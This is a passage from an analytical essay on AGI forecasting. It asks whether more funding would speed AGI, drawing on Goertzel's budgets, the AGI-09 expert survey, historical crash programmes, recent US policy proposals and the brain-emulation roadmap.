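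In 2010 Goertzel gave a detailed budget. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five people to make the software run well across many machines, five for robotics, five for virtual worlds, and five for support and management. Adding himself, his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager made 33 people. At $130,000 each, their pay and overheads would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. Five years would cost $25 million in the United States, or as little as $10 million if he hired more people elsewhere. He said his answer had hardly changed in five years. If so, he had wanted a medium-sized software company all along, with staff who could work on AGI full time.

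Goertzel's 2010 plan ran for five years, like his 2006 estimate for Novamente, but it had a more modest goal, an "AGI toddler" in a robot or a virtual world. He allowed that even this might take seven or eight years. He thought the step from toddler to scientist might not take much longer, but he did not include it in the budget.

### A founder's interest in short dates

In its April 2007 report, Futurismic objected that the head of an AI company probably had a vested interest in making such a claim. Over the next few years, Goertzel replied that he had examined himself for wishful thinking and still believed in the design. He also pointed out that his projections had always assumed adequate funding, and he acknowledged that he had no rigorous calculation behind his estimate of three to ten years.

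He also said that the exact time mattered little to him. If his estimate was off by a factor of five, so that the work took 15 to 50 years, he would consider it about equally worthwhile, and only a factor of ten would make him think seriously about changing direction. This makes his enthusiasm for the work easier to defend, but it makes the short dates much less informative, because an investor would judge a five-year proposal very differently from a 25-year one.

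Goertzel understood that investors cared about dates. In 2010 he complained that a rich person who read Kurzweil would see the date 2029 and probably start to worry about AGI around 2025. An early date was therefore useful to him, even if he believed it. His sincerity does not fully answer the objection, because people who are unusually optimistic about AGI are more likely to found AGI companies. None of this shows that his argument was wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence that does not depend on his confidence.

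Goertzel's previous company, Webmind, provides some evidence on whether money was the main thing missing. Webmind had more than 120 employees, and between 1998 and 2001 it had an AGI research team of 45, larger than the one he asked for in 2010. Goertzel described it as well funded for a brief period, and said he had been refining the same basic design since about 1996. Webmind did not produce an AGI, or even the artificial infant that Novamente was still working towards in 2006. He thought the prototypes had been valuable, partly because they taught him what not to do. Webmind lasted only a few years, so it is a weak test of what steady funding could have achieved. But its record fits his remark to Nason about conceptual failure better than it fits the idea that he mainly lacked money.

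### From Novamente to Hyperon

OpenCog began in 2008 with help from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks and benefits of smarter-than-human AI, where Goertzel was director of research. The Institute and Novamente each paid for some of the work, and volunteers did the rest. By 2010 Goertzel expected to have enough money to employ a handful of people full-time for two years. Graduate students at Xiamen University in China were using the software to control robots.

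In 2010 Goertzel put OpenCog's version of the design at about 40% implemented, the same figure he had given for Novamente's in 2006. The two designs were not identical, so the figures do not prove that the work had stood still. He explained that the programmers had mostly implemented whatever was useful for paying customers, which supports his complaint about funding, and that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of its abilities. His explanation also means that an investor could learn little from the percentage about the time remaining. If three full-time people had worked on nothing else, they would have put in roughly ten person-years by 2010, even without new money. That was his whole estimate for the infant.

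He knew he needed a striking demonstration to attract money, but he also needed money to build one. He called this demonstration an "AGI Sputnik". He had already predicted in 2006 that a single announcement of a moderate breakthrough would make the field explode.

Ten years after the 2010 budget, Goertzel was still looking for funding. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* reports a 2020 interview with him, when he was running SingularityNET, a foundation that promotes decentralised AI. He said his company could "fairly likely" reach human-level AGI in five to seven years if it could raise reasonable funding for OpenCog Hyperon, a new version of the system. He also complained that existing computing infrastructure was poorly suited to AGI, although in 2007 he had told Nason that hardware would not be the limitation.

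By 2020 Google's DeepMind and OpenAI had plenty of money and were openly trying to build AGI. Goertzel thought they were wasting it on "intellectual dead ends", and expected deep neural networks to stop making progress fairly soon. This fits what he said in 2007 about the importance of the right design, but it weakens the general case for spending more on the field. He claimed in 2020 that money would bring AGI soon if it went to the right architecture, and he still recommended his own.

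His predicted dates have stayed about the same number of years away. His 2020 forecast for a funded effort was 2025 to 2027. The NESS (2024), a blog of the New England Skeptical Society, reported in March that he expected both AGI and a superintelligent successor within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032.

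## Whether more money would have shortened the schedule

Extra people could presumably speed up some of the work of building AGI, but there would also be some waiting that they could not shorten. Goertzel thought there was very little waiting. Many of his colleagues thought there was a lot, and some feared that a large increase in funding would harm the work.

### A simple model of effort

A formula makes the disagreement easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented:

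T = S + P / N^λ

- T is the number of years until someone builds AGI.
- S is the number of years that no amount of hiring can remove, such as time spent waiting for a discovery in another field.
- P is the work that people can share out, measured in researcher-years. One researcher working alone would need P years to do it.
- N is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) measures how much effort people lose to duplication, meetings and waiting for one another. If λ is 1, they lose nothing, and doubling the staff halves the time. If λ is 0.5, a funder has to quadruple the staff to halve the time.

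Suppose P is 150. That is close to the 165 staff-years in Goertzel's 2010 budget (33 people for five years), although his budget only covered an "AGI toddler". The formula then gives these waiting times, in years:

| Researchers | No fixed wait, no lost effort (S = 0, λ = 1) | No fixed wait, much lost effort (S = 0, λ = 0.5) | A fixed wait of 25 years, no lost effort (S = 25, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
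| 3 | 50 | 87 | 75 |
| 15 | 10 | 39 | 35 |
| 150 | 1 | 12 | 26 |

If there is no fixed wait and no lost effort, a funder who wants AGI should hire as many people as possible, since 150 researchers cost no more in total than three and finish 49 years sooner. If people lose a lot of effort, hiring still shortens the schedule but raises the total cost. Fifteen people would take 39 years, or about 580 researcher-years, while 150 would take 12 years, or about 1,840 researcher-years, so the larger team costs roughly three times as much. With a fixed wait of 25 years, going from three researchers to fifteen saves 40 years, but adding another 135 saves only nine.

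Goertzel's position implies a small S, because he thought the ideas were available, and a λ close to 1, because one team following one design should duplicate little work. The view that AGI had to wait for neuroscience implies a large S, unless the funder spent the money on neuroscience.

Nobody could measure S or λ in 2007, and Novamente's progress would not have helped much in estimating them. With three researchers, the formula gives 50, 87 or 75 years, depending on the assumptions, so five years without AGI from a team of that size would not have shown which assumptions were right.

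### The survey at AGI-09

The best evidence of what other AGI researchers thought about money comes from a survey that Goertzel helped to run. In March 2009 he questioned 21 people at AGI-09, the conference in Washington that followed the one in Memphis. He worked with Seth Baum, who later co-founded an institute that studies global catastrophes, and with his own father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, gave the highlights in a futurist magazine. A journal paper followed, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), *How long until human-level AI?*

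Eleven of the respondents worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students. Six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, and two were researchers at large corporations. The other two were an administrator at a non-profit and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

The interviewers asked when AI would reach each of four milestones:

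- passing the Turing test;
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about eight or nine years old;
- doing scientific work that deserves a Nobel Prize;
- exceeding human intelligence.

For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates for the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. These are nearly the same as the medians Müller and Bostrom found a few years later for a machine that could do most human jobs.

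Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post about the magazine article, Elhefnawy (2010) counted 15 of the 21 respondents as expecting a computer to pass the test by the 2040s. He also noted that a significant share answered "never" to some questions, particularly the one about superhuman intelligence. But according to Goertzel and colleagues, even the most pessimistic respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would reach some of the milestones within a few decades.

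Respondents also disagreed about the order of the milestones, though none expected superhuman intelligence to come first. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its mental superiority. Another thought a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child. This disagreement would have been a problem for a funder, who needs to know which results would show that a programme is on course.

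The meaning of the Turing test was also uncertain. Some respondents asked which version was meant, and the interviewers encouraged them to think of an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass the shorter test. Respondents who did not ask may have estimated a date for an easier test.

### How little the extra money changed

The interviewers also asked respondents to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year. According to AI Impacts, this changed their predicted dates by only a few years.

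Some copies of the questionnaire had a typing error and offered $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so the answers mix reactions to the two sums. This probably matters less than it seems, because either sum was far more than the field could have spent sensibly at first. Wang had found only thirteen AGI projects in 2007, and even $1 billion would employ about 7,700 people for a year at the $130,000 per person in Goertzel's 2010 budget.

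In the formula, such a huge increase in N should remove nearly all the divisible work if people lose little effort, leaving S, the fixed wait. If a respondent expected a machine to pass the test in 2040, 31 years away, and moved the date five years earlier, S would be about 26 years. Alternatively, the respondent might think λ is close to zero, so most of the extra people would achieve nothing.

According to Goertzel and colleagues, respondents gave two reasons to expect a long wait that more money would not shorten. Many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated, capable researchers, and that massive funding would not produce these. One thought that researchers would have to develop AGI with tools built on earlier tools, and that these tools would take time to mature even in a crash programme.

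Many respondents also feared that funders would waste money on the wrong targets. Several thought massive funding would slow the field down because scholars would turn from research to administration and making money. One respondent expected corruption and, in the long run, less tolerance of dissenting views. If these respondents were right, λ would be below zero, meaning that each additional researcher would reduce the field's total output.

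Several respondents preferred giving modest sums to a variety of groups over giving a large sum to one crash programme with a single approach. In the journal paper, Baum and colleagues similarly found the experts sceptical about massive funding, especially if it went to relatively few approaches.

McCarthy's proposed fellowships, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a breakthrough, show why spreading the money could help. If twenty fellows try independent ideas, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If they all work on one idea with a 5% chance of being right, their chance of success is still only 5%. But small grants are a poor way to finish a project that needs a large team. Most of the AGI-09 respondents, like Goertzel, favoured a design that integrates many approaches, which is a lot for one fellow to build. None of the more specific methods in the survey had strong support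 from more than a few respondents.

### How far to trust the answers

Goertzel and colleagues argued that the respondents' doubts about massive funding were very likely sincere, because they were the people who would gain most from it. This is reasonable, and Goertzel deserves some credit for publishing a result that weakened his own case. But an AGI researcher could also lose from a large programme. Someone with an unusual design might reasonably expect the money to go to a rival, who could then hire all the available programmers.

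The sample was also small and unrepresentative. The median of 21 answers is the eleventh in order, so a few different respondents could have changed it noticeably. One respondent seems to have understood "best guess" as something other than an even chance. AI Impacts thinks AGI conference attendees are probably much more optimistic than other experts about when human-level AI will arrive. It is less clear how this optimism would affect their views on funding, since an optimist might think either that money is all the field needs or that the work will soon succeed without it.

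The survey is better evidence against a Manhattan Project for AGI than against Goertzel's request. He wanted about $5 million a year, and the interviewers asked about $100 billion a year, 20,000 times as much. Someone who thought most of the larger sum would be wasted could still have supported a grant for thirty people. The respondents who recommended modest funding for several groups might well have done so, though they would have wanted other designs to get the same chance.

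### Two programmes that governments did fund

Advocates of a concentrated effort usually mentioned the Manhattan Project, while several of the AGI-09 respondents mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project. Both had a government behind them, and their results were very different:

| | Manhattan Project | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|
| Main years | 1942 to 1946 | 1982 to 1992 |
| Cost | About $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money | About ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million at the time |
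| Staff | About 125,000 at its peak | Around 40 researchers at a central institute, later about 100, plus engineers at the large computer makers |
| Aim | An atomic bomb | Parallel computers built for logical inference, which would run programs that understand language and apply expert knowledge |
| What people could already do | Split uranium atoms and estimate how much uranium a bomb would need | Write logic programs that solved small problems |
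| Outcome | Three nuclear explosions in 1945 | Working parallel machines, but not the general abilities that people had hoped for |

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, more than three years before the Manhattan Project began. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235. Their estimate was too low, but governments learned from it that they needed a supply of uranium-235. Separating enough of the isotope from ordinary uranium was a huge industrial job, and so was making plutonium, the other possible bomb material. About nine-tenths of the project's budget went to building factories and producing these materials, and less than a tenth to developing the weapons.

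The Manhattan Project's physicists still had major problems to solve after the project was under way. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction only in December 1942, after the US Army had taken over the project and started to acquire sites. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium from the new reactors, and they had to reorganise the laboratory around a harder one. An advocate of AGI funding could fairly reply to sceptics that researchers don't need to solve every problem before they receive money.

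The Los Alamos scientists could measure what was wrong with their plutonium bomb design. The plutonium released too many stray neutrons, so the bomb would have begun to explode before its parts had come fully together. An AGI team whose system failed to learn abstract reasoning would have had much more trouble finding the cause, which could be a programming error, a weak algorithm, too little teaching or a mistaken theory of how the mind works.

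The Manhattan Project pursued two bomb materials and several ways of enriching uranium at once, rather than the single approach that the AGI-09 respondents' remark about crash programmes might suggest. It could do this because it had a great deal of money and because all the methods relied on physics that the scientists largely agreed about. Funding seven AGI teams would have been a different kind of gamble, because each team would have worked from a different theory of intelligence.

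Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had a more definite technical plan for the Fifth Generation project than the project's reputation suggests. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They designed computers with many processors to do this quickly. The machines worked, but ordinary commercial computers were improving so fast that there was little demand for specialized ones. The programs did not come close to a person's command of language or common sense, which faster inference alone could not supply.

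According to Goertzel and colleagues, several respondents cited the project as a well-funded effort that failed because a single paradigm guided it. Pennachin and Goertzel blamed the lack of a theory of mind. The two explanations are compatible, but one failed project is limited evidence about others, particularly since its researchers were building computers rather than a complete mind.

AGI in 2007 looks much more like the Fifth Generation project than the Manhattan Project. Nobody had demonstrated a small version of general intelligence in software or could calculate the resources a large version would need. In both historical programmes, money paid for what the engineers could specify, which in Goertzel's case meant the artificial infant. A funder who took both precedents seriously might have waited until the infant worked before deciding on a larger programme.

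### The argument for a national programme since 2024

Private companies were already spending huge sums on AI by the time governments took an interest in an AGI programme. On 19 November 2024, all twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, approved 32 recommendations. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* listed first "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

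The commissioners wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI-related products a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill some government orders before others. Their recommendation gives no budget or target date. Its practical steps concern money and supplies, so the commissioners seem to have believed that shortages of these limited progress. Goertzel had a similar view in 2007, but he was asking for programmers to finish his own design.

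They also had a more demanding goal. Their definition of AGI requires a system to match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and surpass the smartest people at every task. This is closer to the superhuman milestone at AGI-09 than to a program that can learn a new job as a person does.

The U.S. effort to outcompete China gave the proposal a motive that the mid-2000s advocates mostly lacked. In February 2025 Axios (2025) interviewed two members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, who are now its chair and vice-chair. Axios reported broad support in both parties for beating China, and said that neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI production from silicon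 wafers to the weights of finished models.

A well-known reply came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because, if the United States sought a monopoly on such a powerful technology, China might steal the work or sabotage the data centres, which are too large to hide. The AGI-09 respondents had doubted that massive funding would achieve much, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors worried about what other countries would do if they thought the project might succeed.

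In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated how large a national project could be. It assumed that the government would pool the country's AI computing resources and spend a share of national output comparable to that of the largest past programmes, such as Apollo. By the end of 2027, such a project might train a model with about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, around 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Epoch thought this would be about two years ahead of the existing trend in computing.

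Advancing computing by two years would not necessarily bring AGI two years sooner, since more computing may not be what is missing. But the figure suggests that the case for public money depends heavily on what others are already spending. In the most favourable version of the formula, with no fixed wait and no lost effort, going from three researchers to thirty saves 45 years, while going from 150 to 300 saves six months. A government that funded AGI in 2007 would have been almost alone, so its money could have made a large difference if the ideas had been ready. By 2025 there was better evidence that large-scale development produced capable systems, but a government had less to add.

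The US government has invoked the Manhattan Project more readily than it has adopted its methods. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). That November, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs the mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. Its goal is to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, not to build AGI through a crash programme.

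The comparison is also difficult because the US government started the atomic bomb project, supervised it and understood the science, whereas private companies lead the work on AI. For this reason, Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two projects polar opposites. A government running a similar programme today would first have to take over work that companies are already doing, or pay them to do it differently. The commission's proposal for long contracts would leave the work with the companies, so it resembles a large procurement programme more than Los Alamos.

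The debate in 2026 has been more about control than about how to speed up. Gibbons, writing in September, thought that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy and that the US government needed time to deal with threats from advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in *AI 2040*, a plan in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Under this plan, governments would deliberately add years to S in the formula.

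In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to help keep the United States ahead. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026), he described its job as coordinating the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with companies and other groups. He did not say specifically what it would do or how it would oversee AI development, so it is at most a possible starting point for a national programme.

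Congress also looks unlikely to pay for a race to AGI soon. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), written after the November elections, the law firm Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but was unsure what could become law under a divided government. The firm also thought the outgoing Congress might restrict exports of AI chips before its term ended.

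## The case that AGI must wait for an understanding of the brain

Neuroscience was the most obvious thing that could have imposed a fixed wait on AGI. People who favoured the brain route started from the undisputed fact that general intelligence already exists in the human brain. Someone who copies the brain, or its principles, knows that at least one design works and only has to find out what it is, while a programmer who invents a design for a mind can't know that it will work until it does.

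This is a good reason to expect the brain route to succeed eventually, but AGI has to wait for it only if nobody finds another workable design first. Neuroscience can't establish that nobody will, so people who believed this had to rely mainly on AI's poor record since 1956.

### Kurzweil's path from scanner to software

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse engineer the brain in three steps:

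1. **Scanning.** Brain scanners had been getting sharper and faster at an exponential rate. By the 2020s he expected robots the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries and record neurons from close by.
2. **Modelling.** Neuroscientists would use the data to write mathematical models of one brain region after another. They could check a model by giving it the same input as the real region and comparing the results.
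3. **Software.** Engineers would simplify the models, run them on fast hardware and combine them with things computers already did well, such as remembering accurately and sharing what they had learned.

Kurzweil could point to some early models of parts of the brain. Lloyd Watts, an engineer, had modeled the pathway that processes sound, and a group in Texas had simulated part of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Kurzweil expected good models of all the brain's several hundred regions by the late 2020s, in time for human-level AI in 2029. In July 2006 he gave the AAAI Fellows a speech on why they could be confident that AI would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. According to Chao and Aggarwal, he told them that timing is the key to success in invention, and that one should study mathematical models of technology trends.

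His timetable for understanding the brain was optimistic, but some others shared his optimism. At the Dartmouth conference that same month, a quarter of the 110 voters thought that within 25 years people might understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

The second step is the weak point, because there is no measure of understanding comparable to a scanner's resolution, and a scan that is twice as sharp need not give twice the insight. Kurzweil answered that there isn't very much to understand. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to between 30 and 100 million because so much of it repeats. The brain's inherited design has to fit within that, so the trillions of connections must come largely from repeated patterns and from learning.

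In 2010 the biologist P. Z. Myers objected that the genome is not a description of the brain. Cells build a brain through a long series of interactions between proteins and between cells, and nobody can work these out from the genetic sequence alone. The genome can be short because it leaves out these interactions, much as a bread recipe leaves out the chemistry of yeast. Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome only to estimate how complicated the design is, and that people would discover the design by studying the brain itself. The reply is fair, but it does little to establish when they would discover it, because even a simple design can take a long time to find. People had watched the planets for thousands of years before Newton found his law of gravitation, which fits on one line.

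### Hawkins and the single principle

Hawkins hoped to avoid modelling hundreds of regions separately, so he concentrated on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that carries out most perception, language and planning. It looks much the same everywhere under a microscope. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation, and that one area handles sight and another handles sound only because they receive different input. In experiments that support his proposal, surgeons redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, and the ferrets learned to see with it.

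If Mountcastle was right, a theory of one patch of cortex would be a theory of nearly all of it. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins proposed such a theory:

- The cortex stores sequences of patterns. This is why someone who knows a song well can sing it from the beginning but would struggle to sing it backwards.
- When part of a stored sequence arrives, the cortex recalls the rest, and this amounts to a prediction of what the senses will report next.
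- The regions form a hierarchy. Those at the bottom deal with details that change quickly, such as edges and single notes, and those at the top deal with stable things, such as a face or a tune. Each region tells the one above which sequence it has recognised, and tells the one below what to expect.
- When the input matches the prediction, the person notices little. When it doesn't, the mismatch travels up the hierarchy until some region can make sense of it.

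Someone walking downstairs in the dark feels a jolt if they expect one more step than there is. On Hawkins's theory, this happens because the cortex wrongly predicted when the foot would land.

Unlike Kurzweil, Hawkins did not become known for predicting a year, but he thought people could start building intelligent machines at once. He co-founded Numenta in 2005, and the company released a first version of its software to developers in 2007. He thought that using the cortex's general principles would be much easier than copying all its details. The machines he had in mind would not resemble people or pass for them, and their senses might be quite different. One might, for example, use a worldwide network of weather stations and learn to predict storms as people learn to predict speech.

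An engineer who accepted all this would still have had to work out how the cortex forms stable concepts from changing input, how it selects what to store, and how a person gets from predicting events to choosing what to do. Knowing that the cortex predicts the next item in a sequence would not have been enough, because many algorithms do that too.

### Copying a brain without a theory of the mind

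Whole brain emulation was meant to avoid most of these questions. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University held a two-day workshop on it, with specialists in neuroscience, microscopy, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) turned the discussions into a roadmap with three main stages.

The first stage is to scan a brain. The practical method in 2008 was to preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair, so most workshop participants thought each point in the image should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A complete map at about this resolution would take up about a billion terabytes even after compression.

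In the second stage, software translates the images into a model, which could be about 100,000 times smaller than the images. The software has to correct distortions, follow each fibre from slice to slice, identify the cell types, find the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimate how strong each one is. Estimating the strengths is difficult because an electron microscope shows a cell's shape but not much of its chemical state. In 2008 nobody knew how much a synapse's shape revealed about its behaviour.

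In the third stage, a computer simulates the model, along with at least a crude body and surroundings. People deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days, and an emulated person presumably would too. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the graphics and physics of existing video games were probably good enough for early tests.

To do all this, researchers need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. They do not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, just as someone can copy a computer program bit by bit without knowing what it does.

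Even so, researchers have to understand a great deal about the parts. In 2008 biologists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, and more than 200 other substances that adjust how neurons respond. At their rate of discovery, they might need another twenty years to find the remaining fifty or so. An emulation that left out an important substance might behave like a brain on a strong drug.

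Research on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also gave reason for caution. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a complete map of their connections in 1986. More than twenty years later, they still could not turn the map into an emulation because they lacked detailed electrical measurements of the neurons, which are very small and hard to study.

The spinal cord also seems to learn, so a person whose brain alone had been copied might lose some control of the body. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested attaching a generic spinal cord, to which the emulated brain might adapt as patients do in rehabilitation. The emulated person could be nearly paralyzed for months, though the extra computing would be negligible.

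### How the level of detail sets the date

Engineers can reproduce what a computer does without simulating every atom in it. They can ignore the exact electric currents and track only the ones and zeros, because small changes in the currents don't affect the logic. Sandberg and Bostrom called this scale separation. Turbulent water lacks it, because small swirls can change the large ones.

Emulation depends on the brain being more like the computer than the water. If it is, the next question is how small the details are that researchers can ignore. Sandberg and Bostrom used a list of eleven levels, from whole mental functions at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. For most levels they estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time. They made one estimate from the trend in supercomputers and another from the slower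 trend in ordinary computers:

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires and how its synapses change | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also the electrical state of many small compartments in each neuron | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of many chemicals in each compartment | 2044 | 2087 |
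| 8 | Also the amounts and states of proteins | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 2111 | 2201 |

Their dates assume that a level 5 model needs 10,000 times as much processing as a level 4 model. The cost of a given amount of supercomputer power was falling tenfold every 3.7 years, so a 10,000-fold drop would take nearly 15 years. For ordinary computers, each tenfold drop took 6.4 years, so the wait would be about 26 years.

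In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two hoped a less detailed model would do, and two thought it might need level 8 or 9, at least at first. So people who agreed about the future of computers could still disagree by 25 years in the table's faster column, or 45 in the slower one, only because they disagreed about biology.

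Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. The date for humans assumes either that computing power follows the faster supercomputer trend or that the project has a much larger budget. On the slower trend, $1 million would not buy a level 5 emulation until 2068. A "Manhattan project" with $1 billion could buy a thousand times as much computing power, which would bring the date forward about 19 years to 2049, just before mid-century.

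These dates also cover only computing power, and the computer could be ready long before there was anything to run on it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the remaining steps specific to emulation, such as processing huge numbers of tissue blocks and identifying synapses automatically, were the hardest to forecast, because few people worked on them and there was no large market to fund progress.

They also thought money would relieve some shortages more than others. A funder could fairly easily buy more microscopes and processors, but investment would do less to fill gaps in neuroscience. On balance, they thought that if researchers pursued emulation successfully, the most likely constraints would be computing power and funding for large scanning facilities. So the people who had examined the brain route most closely did not expect to spend most of the time waiting for a theory of thought. They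 thought a large budget could shorten the wait considerably, and Goertzel thought the same about his own route.

### Measurable progress, and Goertzel's reply

Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. Researchers could emulate a worm first, then a snail or an insect, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a person. They could also train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembered the training. The AGI designers had nothing as convincing to show a funder, because some of their systems were supposed to become intelligent only once all the parts worked together.

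The roadmap also lists assumptions that could turn out to be false, including scale separation and the assumption that a computer can calculate everything relevant that a brain does. If experiments showed that only the smallest level of detail is enough, emulation would probably be infeasible. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, thought that work on emulation could also help philosophers, because emulation requires certain philosophical assumptions to be true. A failed attempt would then teach people something, whereas it was not obvious that they learned anything when an AGI company closed.

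Goertzel accepted much of this argument. In *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI* (Goertzel, 2007), he called it obvious that mapping what the brain does and emulating it in a machine would produce an AI. If the brain turned out to rely on quantum effects, people could build a quantum computer. But he objected to waiting until about 2040, a delay he blamed on scientists' ignorance of higher cognition.

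This is a strong objection to reverse engineering, because Kurzweil's second step can't be finished until the regions that handle planning and abstract thought are understood, and Hawkins had only a theory of how they might work. It is a weaker objection to emulation, which is designed to work without an understanding of higher cognition. Emulation requires knowing how a synapse in the frontal cortex changes, which may be no harder to discover than how one in the visual cortex changes. But Goertzel did not distinguish the two approaches consistently. He described the brain route as learning how the brain works without necessarily imitating it in detail, and a minute later as mapping and emulating it.

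His date of 2040 holds up better than his reason for it. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a similar estimate, "before mid-century", though they were worried mainly about computers, scanners and money. Their agreement with him is weak support for either date, since neither he nor they could say how long the least predictable steps would take.

### The exchange between McDermott and Goertzel

In 2006, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published McDermott's critique of Kurzweil, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*. Goertzel replied the next year in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. According to Proulx's (2007) summary, the reply addressed three of McDermott's objections: that Kurzweil had not proved a singularity was coming, that people could scan a brain into a computer and still not understand human intelligence, and that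 it was unrealistic to expect machines to increase their abilities without limit.

The objection about understanding is the most relevant to the brain route, and how much it matters depends on the goal. Suppose an emulation of an experienced accountant does the accounts, learns a new tax code and takes up chess. It is AGI in the sense that matters here, even if nobody can explain how it works. But Kurzweil also needed machines that would improve themselves, and there is no obvious way to improve an emulation that nobody understands.

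As Goertzel described it, Kurzweil's route to AGI already included a stage for understanding the brain. People would scan brains, build emulations and study them, then use what they had learned to create AGI systems that could improve themselves. An emulation would be easier to study than a living brain, because researchers could record every neuron at once, or switch off a region and rerun the same simulation to see what changed. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected emulations to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience.

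A milder form of McDermott's objection still holds, because complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. Programmers can read every line of a large old program and still spend years working out why it behaves as it does. Nobody could say in 2007 whether studying an emulated brain would take two years or fifty. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, so such a delay would affect the second date much more than the first. McDermott's doubt about unlimited improvement also applies much more to the second date.

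Goertzel partly agreed with McDermott's complaint about proof. He thought Kurzweil was too confident, and that Kurzweil's predictions would have been more interesting with confidence intervals, since people tend to be too sure of their forecasts. He preferred scenario analysis, in which planners describe several quite different futures in detail instead of predicting one. He wanted AI researchers, technology forecasters, and business and social leaders to do this together, and he sketched nine types of scenario as a starting point.

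Three of Goertzel's scenarios bear directly on timing. In steady incremental progress scenarios, AI keeps advancing in small steps. In dead-end scenarios, progress stalls. In what he named the Kurzweil scenario, emulating the human brain produces human-level AI before anything else does. Goertzel considered this last scenario plausible but gave no probabilities, so readers could not tell how much likelier he thought it was than a dead end.

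His own favourite alternative was to put talking parrots in Second Life, each with its own knowledge and habits and a built-in motive to use language correctly. They would learn from conversations with thousands of human players, and their successors might control characters shaped like babies or adults. He thought that systems of this kind could reach human-level AGI before anyone could emulate a whole brain. His proposal did not refute Kurzweil's, and the brain route would still be available if the parrots never progressed beyond simple conversation.

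### Legg's rough sketch of the brain

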